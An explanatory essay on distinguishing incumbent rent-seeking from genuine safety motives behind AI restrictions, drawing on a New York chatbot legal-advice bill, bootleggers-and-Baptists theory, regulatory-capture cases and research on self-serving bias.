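# Telling incumbent rent-seeking apart from genuine safety motives in AI restrictions

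## Rents, safety rules and the AI restrictions in dispute

Many laws and proposals that restrict artificial intelligence (AI) draw support both from people who fear that AI will hurt someone and from people who would lose business to it. Economists call the use of rules to protect one's own income rent-seeking, and they have studied it for decades in trades including medicine and steelmaking. Both groups usually argue from safety, and quite often they are the same people, so their arguments alone rarely show whether a rule protects the public or its backers' income. Judging that also requires looking at what the rule requires, how its backers behave and what happens afterwards.

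A tenant who gets an eviction notice and can't afford a lawyer might ask a chatbot whether the notice is valid. A New York bill, S7263, would make the chatbot's operator liable for damages if the chatbot gave a "substantive" answer that would count as unauthorized practice of a licensed profession if a human gave it. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would be no defence, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's briefing, *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. In the New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026), a committee of the association backs the bill, with amendments, because it says unregulated chatbots can mislead people and expose them to harm, though lawyers also sell the kind of advice that the chatbot gives.

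Lynn White of Long Beach, California, was in roughly that tenant's position. White had fallen behind on payments for a mobile home and initially lost in court with a court-appointed attorney. White appealed without a lawyer, using AI tools to analyze the judge's decisions, research case law and draft responses, and got the eviction notice overturned. The Independent reported that this saved more than $70,000 in penalties and overdue rent. One success can't show how often chatbots are right, and people who lose their homes after following bad advice are less likely to appear in the news. In Australia, the Tenants' Union of NSW tested three popular chatbots with a question about a landlord who had given 41 days' notice by text message. The union warned renters that an answer can sound helpful but still be incomplete or wrong for their situation.

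### Rent and rent-seeking

In economics, a rent is income above what would be needed to keep someone supplying a service. David Henderson, writing for Econlib, an online economics library, imagines a worker who earns $150,000 but would stay in the job for anything over $130,000, and so collects $20,000 in rent. There is nothing wrong with this, or with asking for a raise, since the employer can refuse. Rent-seeking is the narrower practice of spending effort or money to get a rule that creates or protects a rent. The rents that matter here come from keeping rivals out, and they go to incumbents, who already sell a service that a new rule would shield from competition.

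In a hypothetical city, 1,000 tenants a month want an eviction notice checked. Lawyers charge $100, and a chatbot charges $20, which just covers its costs. Assume for now that the answers are equally good, so all the tenants use the chatbot until the city bans it.

- 400 tenants pay a lawyer $100. Each is $80 worse off, which comes to $32,000.
- 600 tenants can't or won't pay $100 and go without. If an answer was worth $60 to them on average, each loses the $40 by which that exceeded the chatbot's price. That comes to $24,000.

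The ban costs tenants $56,000 a month, and the lawyers gain much less than that. Nobody receives the $24,000. It is what economists call a deadweight loss, which arises here because people no longer get answers that they wanted and someone could supply cheaply. How much of the $32,000 the lawyers gain depends on what else they could be doing. Suppose they could earn $70 from other work in the half hour it takes to check a notice. Then $30 of each fee is rent, and the ban transfers $12,000 from tenants to lawyers. The remaining $20,000 is also waste, because it covers the extra cost of using a lawyer's time, at $70 a notice, for work a machine does for $20.

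Even the transfer may end up as a loss to society. Lawyers who expect $12,000 a month from a ban have reason to spend up to $12,000 a month getting and keeping it, and the lobbyists' hours are a real cost. Gordon Tullock made this point in 1967, and Anne Krueger named it "rent-seeking" in 1974. *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (Posner 1974) turned the idea into a simple model. If contenders for a monopoly keep spending until the last dollar adds only a dollar of expected gain, their spending uses up the whole rent. Posner compares this to theft. A stolen radio has only changed hands, but the thief's time and the precautions of everyone who fears thieves are costs to society.

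In that limiting case, the entire $56,000 is a loss. How close real lobbying comes to that limit is much less clear. Henderson reports Krueger's estimate that regulation in India created rents equal to 7.3 percent of national income in 1964, but Krueger did not estimate how much of that value people used up competing for it. Tullock later suggested, tentatively, that democracies don't spend very much on rent-seeking.

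### The case for regulating a service

Suppose instead that the answers are not equally good, because the chatbot sometimes gets a deadline wrong and a tenant loses a home as a result. The ban also prevents those mistakes. If they would have cost tenants more than $56 per answer on average, the ban does tenants more good than harm. At $10,000 per mistake, one wrong answer in a hundred would be enough, but one in a thousand would not. (For the 600 tenants who end up with no advice at all, a mistake counts only where bad advice is worse than none.) The lawyers collect the same $12,000 whether or not the ban passes this test. A rule that passes is a protective rule, meaning that its benefit to the public from avoided harm exceeds its cost to the public, whoever asked for it.

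The standard argument for protecting tenants with a ban, instead of leaving them to avoid bad services, is information asymmetry, meaning the seller knows far more about the service's quality than the buyer does. The OECD's *Competition and Regulation in the Professions and Occupations* (2024), a survey for competition officials, distinguishes experience goods, which buyers can judge only after the fact, from credence goods, which they may never be able to judge. Legal advice is mostly a credence good, because a tenant who loses in court may have had a good lawyer and a hopeless case. If buyers can't tell good work from bad, they pay for the average quality they expect, and sellers who cut corners collect the same price. Quality then falls, and the market for good work may disappear.

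Bad advice also does more harm in some trades than in others, since a missed court deadline may be impossible to fix but a poor haircut grows out. The OECD survey notes that the extra training behind a licence may matter only in a few hard cases with serious consequences, which is one reason its benefit is hard to measure.

The quality of a service can also affect people outside the transaction. A sloppy audit may suit the company that pays for it and hurt the investors who rely on it. A patient may want relief from symptoms when public health requires a cure that stops the infection from spreading. But according to the survey, a working justice system is also a public good, and it suffers when people can't afford legal help. In the eviction case, a rule that raises the quality of advice and prices most tenants out of it could leave the courts worse off.

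### Licences, titles, registers and standards

Governments have three main instruments for regulating an occupation, which differ a good deal in how many suppliers they shut out. The definitions below follow the OECD survey and Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025), in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*.

- **Licensing**: nobody may do the work without a credential from the authorities. Only a lawyer may tell the tenant whether the notice is valid.
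- **Certification**: anyone may do the work, but the law reserves the title. A chatbot may read the notice so long as it doesn't pass itself off as an attorney.
- **Registration**: anyone may do the work after signing a register, with no test of skill. The operator puts its name on a public list, so that an unhappy tenant knows whom to complain about.

About one US worker in five holds an occupational licence, according to Carollo and colleagues. In Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (2026), Stanford law professor David Engstrom said that the lawyers' monopoly exists to keep the quality of legal services high, but that it can also become a way to prop up lawyers' earnings.

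All three instruments act on the supplier. Licensing is the clearest case of a provider restriction, a rule about who or what may supply a service. A performance standard sets how well or how safely the work must be done, regardless of who does it. In *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues give the example of a performance standard that limits a car's exhaust emissions and a design standard that requires every manufacturer to fit a particular catalytic converter. For eviction advice, a performance standard might require a service to get notice periods right at least as often as newly qualified lawyers do on the same questions. A chatbot might meet that standard, but it could never meet a rule that the adviser must be a member of the bar.

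The OECD survey observes that rules for the professions, by contrast, typically control inputs, such as training and qualifications, rather than the quality of the service. That need not be a sign of bad faith, because performance standards work only where a regulator can measure performance, and The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* lists cases where measurement is hard. An examiner can look up the correct notice period, but there is often no right answer to whether a tenant should settle or fight. The same article warns against standards so tight that only one method can meet them. If a standard required a level of "professional judgment" that the regulator recognised only in licensed humans, it would in effect be a provider restriction.

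### Motive, design and effect

People arguing about rent-seeking tend to mix up three questions: what a rule's backers want (motive), what its text requires (design), and what happens once it is in force (effect). Each needs its own evidence. Lobbying records and private letters are evidence of motive. Anyone can read a statute to see its design, but measuring its effect usually takes years.

A restriction can leave people worse off even if nobody behind it wants higher legal fees. Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsors the New York bill, defends it for a reason unrelated to lawyers' incomes. Pretending to hold a professional licence is already a crime in the state, and Gonzalez (2026), in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, argues that chatbots should face the same standard as human impostors. If she is sincere, the aim is to protect a title, which is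 the job of certification. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), a commentary, accepts that impersonation is a genuine problem but objects that the bill's liability reaches far beyond it. If the objection is right, and if operators respond by refusing all questions about evictions, people like White lose help that they had and may get nothing in its place.

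Selfish backers can likewise support a good rule. US regulators limit the amount of cotton dust in the air of textile mills. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that the large firms, having paid to comply, had stopped asking for changes to the limit, presumably because the cost of compliance now kept newcomers out. Even if Viscusi was right about their motive, the workers still breathe cleaner air, and whether the limit is worthwhile depends on its benefits to workers' health and the cost of ventilation, not on why the mill owners accepted it. The evidence for that motive is also weaker than it looks. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) cite Viscusi's remark as an example of jumping to conclusions, since a rule can also last because of inertia, the many veto points in American lawmaking or public support.

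Carpenter and Moss's book is about regulatory capture, which they define as the steering of regulation away from the public interest and toward an industry's interest by that industry's own efforts. Someone who alleges capture has to say what the public interest would have required, specifically enough that they could be proved wrong. They also have to show that policy moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Showing that an industry benefits from a rule is "deeply insufficient" by itself. Carpenter and Moss admit that so strict a test will miss some real cases, but they think observers currently see capture far too often.

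George Stigler, whose work shaped the economic theory of regulation, deduced the purpose of a law from its effects. But practically every rule moves money around. As the economist Roger Noll pointed out, anyone who looks for winners is almost certain to find some, along with an organisation that represents them.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one, from weak capture, where special interests have reduced a rule's benefit without eliminating it. On their definitions, even a rule written wholly to serve an industry can be weakly captured, and therefore better than no rule. A weakly captured rule needs repair, because repealing it would make the public worse off.

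### The kinds of AI restriction at issue

The disputed AI rules differ widely in design. Some bar AI from doing licensed work. The New York State Bar Association committee says states have often begun with mental and behavioral health services, and cites laws in Nevada, Utah and Illinois. Other rules let AI do the work but require a qualified human to supervise it or sign it off. Liability rules leave the service legal but make its operator pay for any damage it causes. Disclosure rules require only that users know they are dealing with a machine. In the arts, much of the argument is about whether developers need permission to train models on books, pictures and recordings. Still other rules apply to the most capable models, such as requirements for safety tests before release. The incumbents who might gain from these are AI companies themselves, if they can afford tests that smaller rivals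 can't.

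## Bootleggers and Baptists: why opposed motives back the same rule

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined the US government's Council on Wage and Price Stability, where he reviewed rules proposed by other agencies. He recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that industry representatives did not always oppose the costly rules, and that some feared the council would succeed in getting rid of them.

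### Why industries ask for rules instead of cash

George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. One of his examples is the US quotas on oil imports, which by his figures cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, though $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the industry equally well. Refiners didn't ask for the cash because anyone who opened a refinery would have claimed a share. Officials justified the quotas on grounds of national defence, but Stigler pointed out that a tariff would have served that aim more cheaply, since the Treasury would have collected the profits that the quotas gave away.

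Stigler drew a general hypothesis from cases like this: every industry or occupation with enough political power will try to control entry.

Keeping rivals out costs the public more than it earns the industry, but Stigler argued that few voters find it worthwhile to oppose it. In the hypothetical city where a chatbot ban costs tenants $56,000 a month and earns lawyers $12,000 in economic rent, suppose 40 lawyers do the work. Each gains $300 a month for as long as the ban lasts, enough to justify a membership fee and some letters to the city council. A tenant loses at most $80, perhaps once a decade, and most of those who will lose it don't yet know they will get an eviction notice. According to a 2021 essay in ProMarket, Stigler drew here on the economist Mancur Olson's idea that compact groups organise more easily than scattered ones.

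By the same reasoning, incumbents should do worse when their customers are also organised. Veterinarians work largely for livestock farmers, and Stigler found that states with more livestock per rural resident licensed veterinarians later.

Stigler's "as a rule" was too strong, and another essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among his article's weaknesses. His colleague Sam Peltzman later revised the theory so that no single group gets everything it wants. In his version, regulators have to balance the demands on them, and so they serve at least part of the public interest.

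### The Sunday liquor laws

Stigler's theory largely leaves out people who campaign for a rule but make no money from it, and Yandle added them. Laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays suit both Baptists, who object to drinking, and bootleggers, who sell illegally and have no legal competitors that day. Regulators also like these laws because they are easy to administer.

In Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), the Baptists supply a public reason that a politician can repeat, and the bootleggers put some of their expected profits into politics. Yandle thinks it takes both. Legislators need money to campaign, but they also need a reason for their vote that they can defend in public. After the law passes, the Baptists watch for violations, so the bootleggers don't have to.

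Bootleggers and Baptists disagree over the details of the rule. A ban on *drinking* on Sundays might please the Baptists even more, but the bootleggers would lose their customers, so they want a ban on legal sales. Yandle claims that backers with a financial interest usually care about such details, while moral backers may care most about the principle. He therefore expected environmental law to have rules that prescribe a technology or treat new plants more strictly than existing ones, and few taxes on pollution. Incumbents would have to pay a pollution tax themselves, and newcomers would be free to find cheaper ways to be clean.

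Yandle uses the liquor story as an illustration and documents no bootlegger lobbying for a closing law. By 1999 he described the bootleggers as gleefully tolerating the laws. The cases that follow are better evidence.

### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can profit even from a rule that it has to obey. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when this happens in a market with one dominant firm and many small ones. If a rule makes production dearer for the small firms, they produce less and the price goes up. The dominant firm gains if the price it can charge for its existing output rises by more than its own average cost. In their model,

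price rise = *R* ÷ (1 + *d* ÷ (*s* × *m*))

where *R* is the increase in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit), *m* is their combined share of the market, and *d* and *s* are elasticities, which measure how strongly buyers and the small firms respond to price.

Suppose a safety rule adds $1 to the cost of each toy for the dominant firm and $3 for its small rivals, which hold half the market and have an *s* of 2. If parents buy almost as many toys when prices rise, with a *d* of 0.5, the price goes up by $2 and the dominant firm earns an extra $1 per toy. If parents readily switch to other products, with a *d* of 4, the price goes up by only 60 cents and the dominant firm loses 40 cents per toy.

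Such a gap in costs often comes from size. A $1 million laboratory adds 10 cents to the cost of each toy for a company that makes ten million, and $100 for one that makes ten thousand. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman similarly argues that large firms can bear the expense of trials proving a drug safe and effective far better than small innovators can, even if requiring the trials is good for health on balance. Viscusi suspected the same of the large textile mills that stopped objecting to limits on cotton dust.

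A rule that only raises costs and prices makes society poorer. But Salop and Scheffman allow that buyers may benefit, even at a higher price, if the product becomes more valuable to them. A toy without lead paint is a likely example. Their calculation covers only buyers and sellers, so it leaves out benefits to anyone else, such as people downwind of a power plant.

### Scrubbers and high-sulfur coal

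The sulfur content of American coal varies up to tenfold, and much western coal has less sulfur than eastern coal. A 1971 standard limited new power plants to 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million BTU of heat. Power companies could comply by installing scrubbers, which remove sulfur from the exhaust gas, or by buying western coal. Companies from Illinois to Louisiana were increasingly buying western coal, and eastern coal interests wanted that to stop.

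The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act gave the miners' union and environmental groups most of what they wanted. New plants had to cut their emissions by a set percentage with the best available equipment, whatever coal they burned. A company that had to pay for a scrubber anyway had much less reason to pay extra for clean coal. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler of Yale Law School wrote a history of the episode, summarised in *Regulation* magazine as *The Clean Air Act: Two Views* (1981). In their account, the serious alternative was a stricter limit on emissions that let companies choose how to meet it. The union and the environmental groups lobbied together, and the alternative failed. A Sierra Club spokesman lamented that high-sulfur coal was having trouble finding buyers.

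Environmentalists had their own reasons to back the rule. A company can't fake a $200 million piece of equipment, as Robert Crandall observed in *An Acid Test for Congress?* (1984), and a later government would probably not have it removed. But the costs fell unevenly. A 1978 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) study cited by Crandall put the increase in electricity rates at up to 11 percent in the Southwest and 0.3 percent in the industrial Midwest. Crandall also argues that the rule kept pollution up because it made new plants expensive, which gave companies a reason to keep dirty old ones running.

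Ackerman and Hassler thought the scrubber requirement made the air worse in some populous areas. Lowell Smith and Russell Randle replied in *Comment on Beyond the New Deal* (1981) that this analysis mostly concerned a stricter proposal from 1978. (Smith worked at the EPA and Randle used to, but they wrote as private individuals.) The rule that the EPA adopted in 1979 let plants with low-sulfur coal remove a smaller share of their emissions. The agency projected that in 1995 emissions under this rule would be 14 percent lower nationally than under the 1971 standard, and 3 percent lower in the Midwest. The Midwestern projection assumed that a new type of scrubber would be cheaper than the old one. If both cost the same, Midwestern emissions would be slightly higher than under the 1971 standard. Smith and Randle also say that the lower limit would have achieved about as much for about the same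 money, within the model's margin of error.

These are forecasts, and Smith had managed one of the EPA's studies. Still, they make it hard to argue that the country would have been better off with the 1971 standard. The protection of eastern coal is much better documented, since Congress wrote a preference for "locally available coal" into the bill. In Carpenter and Moss's terms this looks like weak capture, and Congress eventually repaired the rule. According to the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, the 1990 amendments capped total sulfur dioxide from power plants and let companies comply by switching coal, installing scrubbers or buying permits.

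The Clean Air Act's leniency toward existing plants may have done more damage than its scrubber requirement. Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke, whose book is discussed in NYU Law's *A Law's Tragic Flaw*, report that power companies kept old coal plants running for decades longer than legislators had expected. Those plants' emissions are estimated to have caused hundreds of thousands of deaths.

### Mattel's laboratories

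In 2007 several dozen companies recalled toys and other products, many of them contaminated with lead. Mattel, the largest US toymaker, and its subsidiary Fisher-Price accounted for six of the recalls and more than two million toys. Congress responded in 2008 by setting strict limits on lead and requiring makers of children's products to have them tested by independent laboratories. The Los Angeles Times article *Third-party safety tests not required for Mattel* (2009) reported that Mattel was allowed to test its products in its own laboratories instead.

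The law has an exception that lets a manufacturer own a "firewalled" laboratory if it meets certain conditions. *Accreditation of Seven Laboratories As "Firewalled" Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* (Ewell, 2009) lists these conditions for the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The laboratory must protect consumers at least as well as an outside one would. It must also shield its results from the manufacturer's influence, tell the commission at once of any attempt to interfere, and let employees report such attempts in confidence. After reviewing training records, manuals and organisation charts, the commission's staff recommended approving seven Mattel laboratories but opposed two of the tests Mattel had asked to run. The commissioners approved the laboratories 3–0 and issued no press release.

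Mattel "pushed hard" for the exception while Congress was writing the law, according to Claims Journal (2009). *Plastic Politics*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, says the company spent $1 million to get it. But Claims Journal's figure of more than $1 million covers Mattel's lobbying in 2008 generally, and the San Mateo Daily Journal's later figure of about $1.5 million isn't specific to the exception either.

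Smaller companies had to pay outside laboratories from several hundred to many thousands of dollars, and the Handmade Toy Alliance (2009) protested. The commission's next approvals brought the total to 11 laboratories, nine of them Mattel's. Mattel answered that qualified staff a few feet from the production line let it test more than any other toymaker, and it had had no lead recalls since 2007.

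Mattel, a large firm whose recalls had helped to cause the law, got an exception that was formally open to every firm but useful to very few. This doesn't show that Mattel wanted the law. The lead limits protect children regardless of who owns the laboratory, as long as the tests are honest. The obvious remedy for small toymakers is cheaper testing, and Congress later required the commission to seek public comment on how to reduce the cost.

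### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators and spray cans when two chemists proposed in 1974 that they were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, resisted limits on them for over a decade, then announced in September 1986 that it would support international limits.

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, attribute DuPont's change of position on CFCs to a combination of science, politics and money. British scientists had discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and DuPont's own scientists concluded the next year that growing CFC production would significantly deplete ozone. By then CFCs were also a poor business, with prices flat in real terms for more than a decade. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals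 had the chemical engineering to make them. A DuPont manager quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* said that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". But customers wouldn't buy the substitutes while CFCs were available, which is why DuPont had dropped its research on them in the early 1980s.

Self-interest also explains what DuPont continued to oppose. When the United States restricted CFCs in spray cans in the 1970s and Europe did not, American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market. In 1987 DuPont was still telling Congress that no crisis justified "unilateral regulation", according to *Du Pont*, a critical case study by Greenpeace. The company wanted a rule that also bound its foreign competitors, and it wanted 20 to 30 years to make the change, while the EPA wanted ten.

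The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required a 50 percent cut in CFC production by 2000, and in March 1988 DuPont said it would phase out CFCs altogether. An INSEAD business school teaching case credits that decision with helping the ozone layer heal, which scientists documented 30 years later. Governments would have rejected an effective rule if they had treated DuPont's expected profits as a reason to reject the treaty.

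### What the theory implies about a rule

The theory holds, roughly, that rules pass when somebody works hard for them, and that people work hardest when each of them stands to gain a lot. Politicians also need a reason they can give in public. A rule backed both by people who stand to gain and by people who supply a public reason is therefore more likely to pass, and to last, than a rule with only one kind of backer. Incumbents gain more by shutting rivals out than from a subsidy they would have to share, and they seldom want a tax they would have to pay. So if several rules would serve the public reason about equally well, the one that passes will tend to exclude somebody.

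This argument doesn't depend on how much harm the rule prevents. Eastern coal companies would have wanted scrubbers whether or not sulfur dioxide damaged anyone's lungs, and a worldwide ban on CFCs would have created the same market for substitutes even if CFCs had been harmless. To find out whether such rules are protective, someone has to study what sulfur dioxide does to lungs and what CFCs do to the ozone layer. The R Street Institute, a think tank, applies the theory to AI companies that call for regulation and concludes that their coalitions with safety advocates have all the drawbacks of direct industry lobbying, but it doesn't examine how much harm the regulation would prevent.

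The theory gives the Baptists, including those in AI, a reason to read the details of the rules they support. The environmentalists of 1977 could have backed a lower emissions limit without also insisting on scrubbers.

### Whether the theory could be wrong

The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory explains very little if it fits every coalition after the fact. Yandle wrote in 1999 that, once someone has explained the theory, bootleggers and Baptists "are everywhere". His account of the Kyoto climate agreement applies the labels broadly. Corn growers who defend an ethanol subsidy on climate grounds are bootleggers dressed as Baptists, and so is the agriculture secretary who agrees with them. The European Union is a bootlegger because it objects to a scheme that would save American firms money. It's hard to think of anyone with a view on climate policy whom these labels couldn't fit. Econlib's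 *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* points out that the theory, at least in its 1983 version, also leaves out voters. If most people in a town want the bars shut on Sunday, their support may be enough to explain the rule without the bootleggers.

Susan Dudley, a former regulator, defends the theory in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018). In her experience the phenomenon is universal, though the kind of Baptist argument that wins changes from one administration to the next. This is a significant concession, because a pattern found behind every rule can't help distinguish one rule from another.

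A better defence is that the theory predicts details of rules, so it can be tested on rules that nobody chose to illustrate it. One of Stigler's two tests used state limits on the weight of trucks. Every American state had such limits by the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railroads, mainly over short distances. If the railroads had influenced the limits, they should have been tighter where rail journeys were short, and they were. Limits were also looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good, though a legislature that only wanted to protect its roads would also have allowed heavier trucks on good ones. Together the three factors accounted for half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The rules in Texas and Louisiana were more direct evidence of railroad influence. They allowed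 14,000 pounds of cargo on a truck that served one railroad station, but only 7,000 on a truck that served two or more and so competed with the trains.

Stigler's other test was less successful. For 11 occupations, he tested whether states licensed an occupation earlier if it was larger or more concentrated in big cities, which should have given it more political power. Nine of the 22 estimates were statistically significant, all in the direction he expected. Stigler conceded that the results were "not robust" and thought that crude data might be largely responsible.

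## What an interested group's support proves about a rule

Opponents of an AI restriction often argue that its backers would profit from it, so their talk of safety is a pretext and the rule is therefore bad. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) makes a more careful argument of this kind against laws written specially for AI, which is that large technology companies are well placed to shape such laws, and the laws then entrench those companies. Dickinson also gives reasons that don't depend on who profits, such as how little legislators can know about a technology that is still changing.

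A profit motive isn't enough to discredit a position, because both sides of most disputes have one. New York's chatbot bill would financially benefit lawyers if it passed and chatbot operators if it failed. Carpenter and Moss call it "corrosive capture" when an industry gets rules weakened against the public interest, and they think much of the recent discussion of capture has really been about this.

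Profiting from a rule gives its backers a motive to exaggerate the danger, but it doesn't show that they did. Carpenter and Moss quote a P. D. James character who thought every death was suspicious "if one looked only at motive". Even when safety is a pretext, the danger may be real. DuPont expected to make money from replacing CFCs, which were destroying the ozone layer.

Wallach, reviewing Carpenter and Moss's book in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, suggests why the argument is popular anyway. Someone who alleges capture doesn't have to show that a policy is bad, and can dismiss its defenders as tools of the industry.

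### How far support should shift an opinion

Incumbents' support for a rule may at least be a bad sign. How bad depends on how often they back good rules and how often they back bad ones. The figures below are invented for illustration.

Suppose that of 200 proposed rules, 100 are protective and 100 are rent-creating, here meaning that they raise incumbents' incomes without preventing enough harm to justify their cost to the public. Incumbents back 80 of the protective rules and 95 of the rent-creating ones, so about 46 percent of the 175 rules they back are protective. Someone who gave a rule a 50 percent chance of being protective should therefore lower that to 46 percent on learning that incumbents support it.

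This is an application of Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of support if protective ÷ chance of support if rent-creating)

Even odds multiplied by 0.80 ÷ 0.95 come to about 0.84 to 1, which is the same 46 percent.

The two rates are close because an incumbent gains from excluding a rival whether or not the rival is dangerous. In the eviction example, lawyers collect $12,000 a month from a chatbot ban however often the chatbot is wrong. In some economic models of licensing, incumbents favour licensing whether or not it helps customers. The rate for protective rules is a little lower because some of those rules, such as a tax on pollution, would cost incumbents money.

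If incumbents backed only 30 of the 100 protective rules, their support would lower the chance that a rule is protective to 24 percent. Treating a bar association's endorsement as damning assumes something like this, and it's hard to see why it would be true of rules that keep rivals out. Ten bar associations with the same income at stake will tend to back the same bills, so the other nine endorsements add little evidence to the first.

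### Support that costs the supporter

Now suppose backing a rule would cost the supporter money, and groups in this position back 30 of the 100 protective rules but only 5 of the 100 rent-creating ones, where the rents would go to somebody else. Of the 35 rules they back, 30 are protective, so their support raises the chance that a rule is protective from 50 percent to about 86 percent. A suspicious reader who initially put that chance at 20 percent should raise it to 60 percent.

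American courts generally exclude hearsay but admit some statements against interest, on the theory that people rarely say things that put their money or liberty at risk unless they believe them. A bar association that asked the legislature to let chatbots read eviction notices would be making a statement against interest. An AI company that delayed its own product because of a danger it had found would provide similar but stronger evidence of sincerity, because it would already have taken the loss.

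Support from a group that a rule appears to hurt deserves extra weight only if the rule really does hurt that group. In the 2000s the cigarette company Philip Morris lobbied hard for the Food and Drug Administration to regulate tobacco, and Congress passed such a law in 2009. A contributor to Carpenter and Moss's book thought it difficult to explain why the company would prefer this outcome. Wallach finds it easy, because regulation would make life hard for upstart competitors. If so, Philip Morris was raising its rivals' costs, and its support deserves no more weight than any other incumbent's. But Wallach offers no evidence of what the company expected, and the law may have been good for smokers either way.

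It also helps to check which side each group took. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and the economist Thomas Hazlett treated this as a model case of capture by stations that wanted no new competitors. According to Wallach, David Moss and Jonathan Decker reviewed the historical record and found that broadcasters were split, with some among the strongest supporters of expansion. The opponents included manufacturers who feared that existing radios would become obsolete and engineers who worried about interference. The engineers had no stations to protect, so their opposition is better evidence for the commission's decision than the manufacturers' is. Some broadcasters' support for expansion is evidence against the decision, unless they expected to get the new channels themselves.

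Few groups have nothing at stake, but a group has no financial reason to back a rent-creating rule that doesn't affect its income. Such groups also seem to cite more sources for their claims. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments that US agencies received on 40 AI proposals and requests for information. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups and government bodies contained more than twice as many citations as comments from businesses, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. Citation counts don't measure the quality of the evidence, and some of these groups often cite their own work. Of the 38 commenters who did so most, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses.

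A group's financial interest justifies discounting its word, but not ignoring evidence that others can check. For example, lawyers see tenants whom chatbots have misled. If a bar association published a hundred such cases, it would show that the harm is real, though not how common it is, however much its members would earn from a ban.

### Sincerity and self-serving bias

The sincerity of a rule's backers is weaker evidence for the rule than it may seem, because people tend to come to believe what benefits them financially. Psychologists call this self-serving bias.

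The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, with several colleagues, ran experiments based on a lawsuit in which the plaintiff wants $100,000 after a collision between a car and a motorcycle. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff 1997) reports a version in which 98 business students were randomly assigned to play plaintiff or defendant and all received the same 27 pages of evidence. The students then guessed how much a judge who had read the same pages had awarded, and earned a reward if their guess was close. After that, each plaintiff had half an hour to settle with a defendant, and every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in legal fees.

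The judge had awarded $30,560. In the 26 pairs who received no further instructions, the plaintiff's guess was on average about $22,000 higher than the defendant's, and 35 percent failed to settle. The experimenters asked the other 23 pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case first. In that group the gap was under $5,000, and 4 percent failed to settle. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had made no difference. They expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

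*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also reviews a study of real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which found a similar bias in judgments of fairness and an effect on strikes. It describes an older experiment in which people judged how much someone should get for ten hours' work if another person got $25 for seven. They said about $35 on average when they had worked the ten hours themselves, and about $30 when the other person had.

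The bias sets in quickly, and it may not require money. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, had law students argue a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading, on sides assigned at random. Most had the case for 40 minutes or less. Over half of those who argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with under a fifth of those who argued against it. A reminder to answer as a "neutral, sober observer" had no detectable effect. Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" because the bias persists after people leave the role and no longer have a motive to distort anything. If that's right, the bias should also affect AI safety campaigners who argue for a rule all day and earn nothing from it.

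Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 competitive debaters, whose tournaments assign sides at random and allow 15 minutes to prepare. Debaters became more likely to believe facts convenient for their side. The average effect was about a fifth of the size found in laboratory studies. It persisted after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, and a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy did not eliminate it.

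Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side also scored higher, which suggests that sincere advocates have an edge. But Eigen and Listokin (2012) found in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?* that overconfident students did worse in mock appeals, at least according to their legal writing instructors.

These experiments don't show how strong the bias is among working lawyers or illustrators, because a few hours in an assigned role is very different from a career in a chosen profession. They do suggest that incumbents will often sincerely support both protective and rent-creating rules. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' formula is then close to one, so sincerity, like ordinary support, should hardly change anyone's opinion of the rule.

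### What it takes to prove capture

Showing that an industry captured a rule is harder than showing that it supported the rule. Carpenter and Moss's three-part standard requires showing what the public interest required, that policy shifted away from it, and that the industry intended the shift and helped cause it.

For a ban on eviction chatbots, the public interest could be judged by calculating whether the chatbot's mistakes cost tenants more than $56 per answer. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking instead at the intent of statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. That works when an agency strays from its statute, but not when the complaint is that incumbents wrote the statute.

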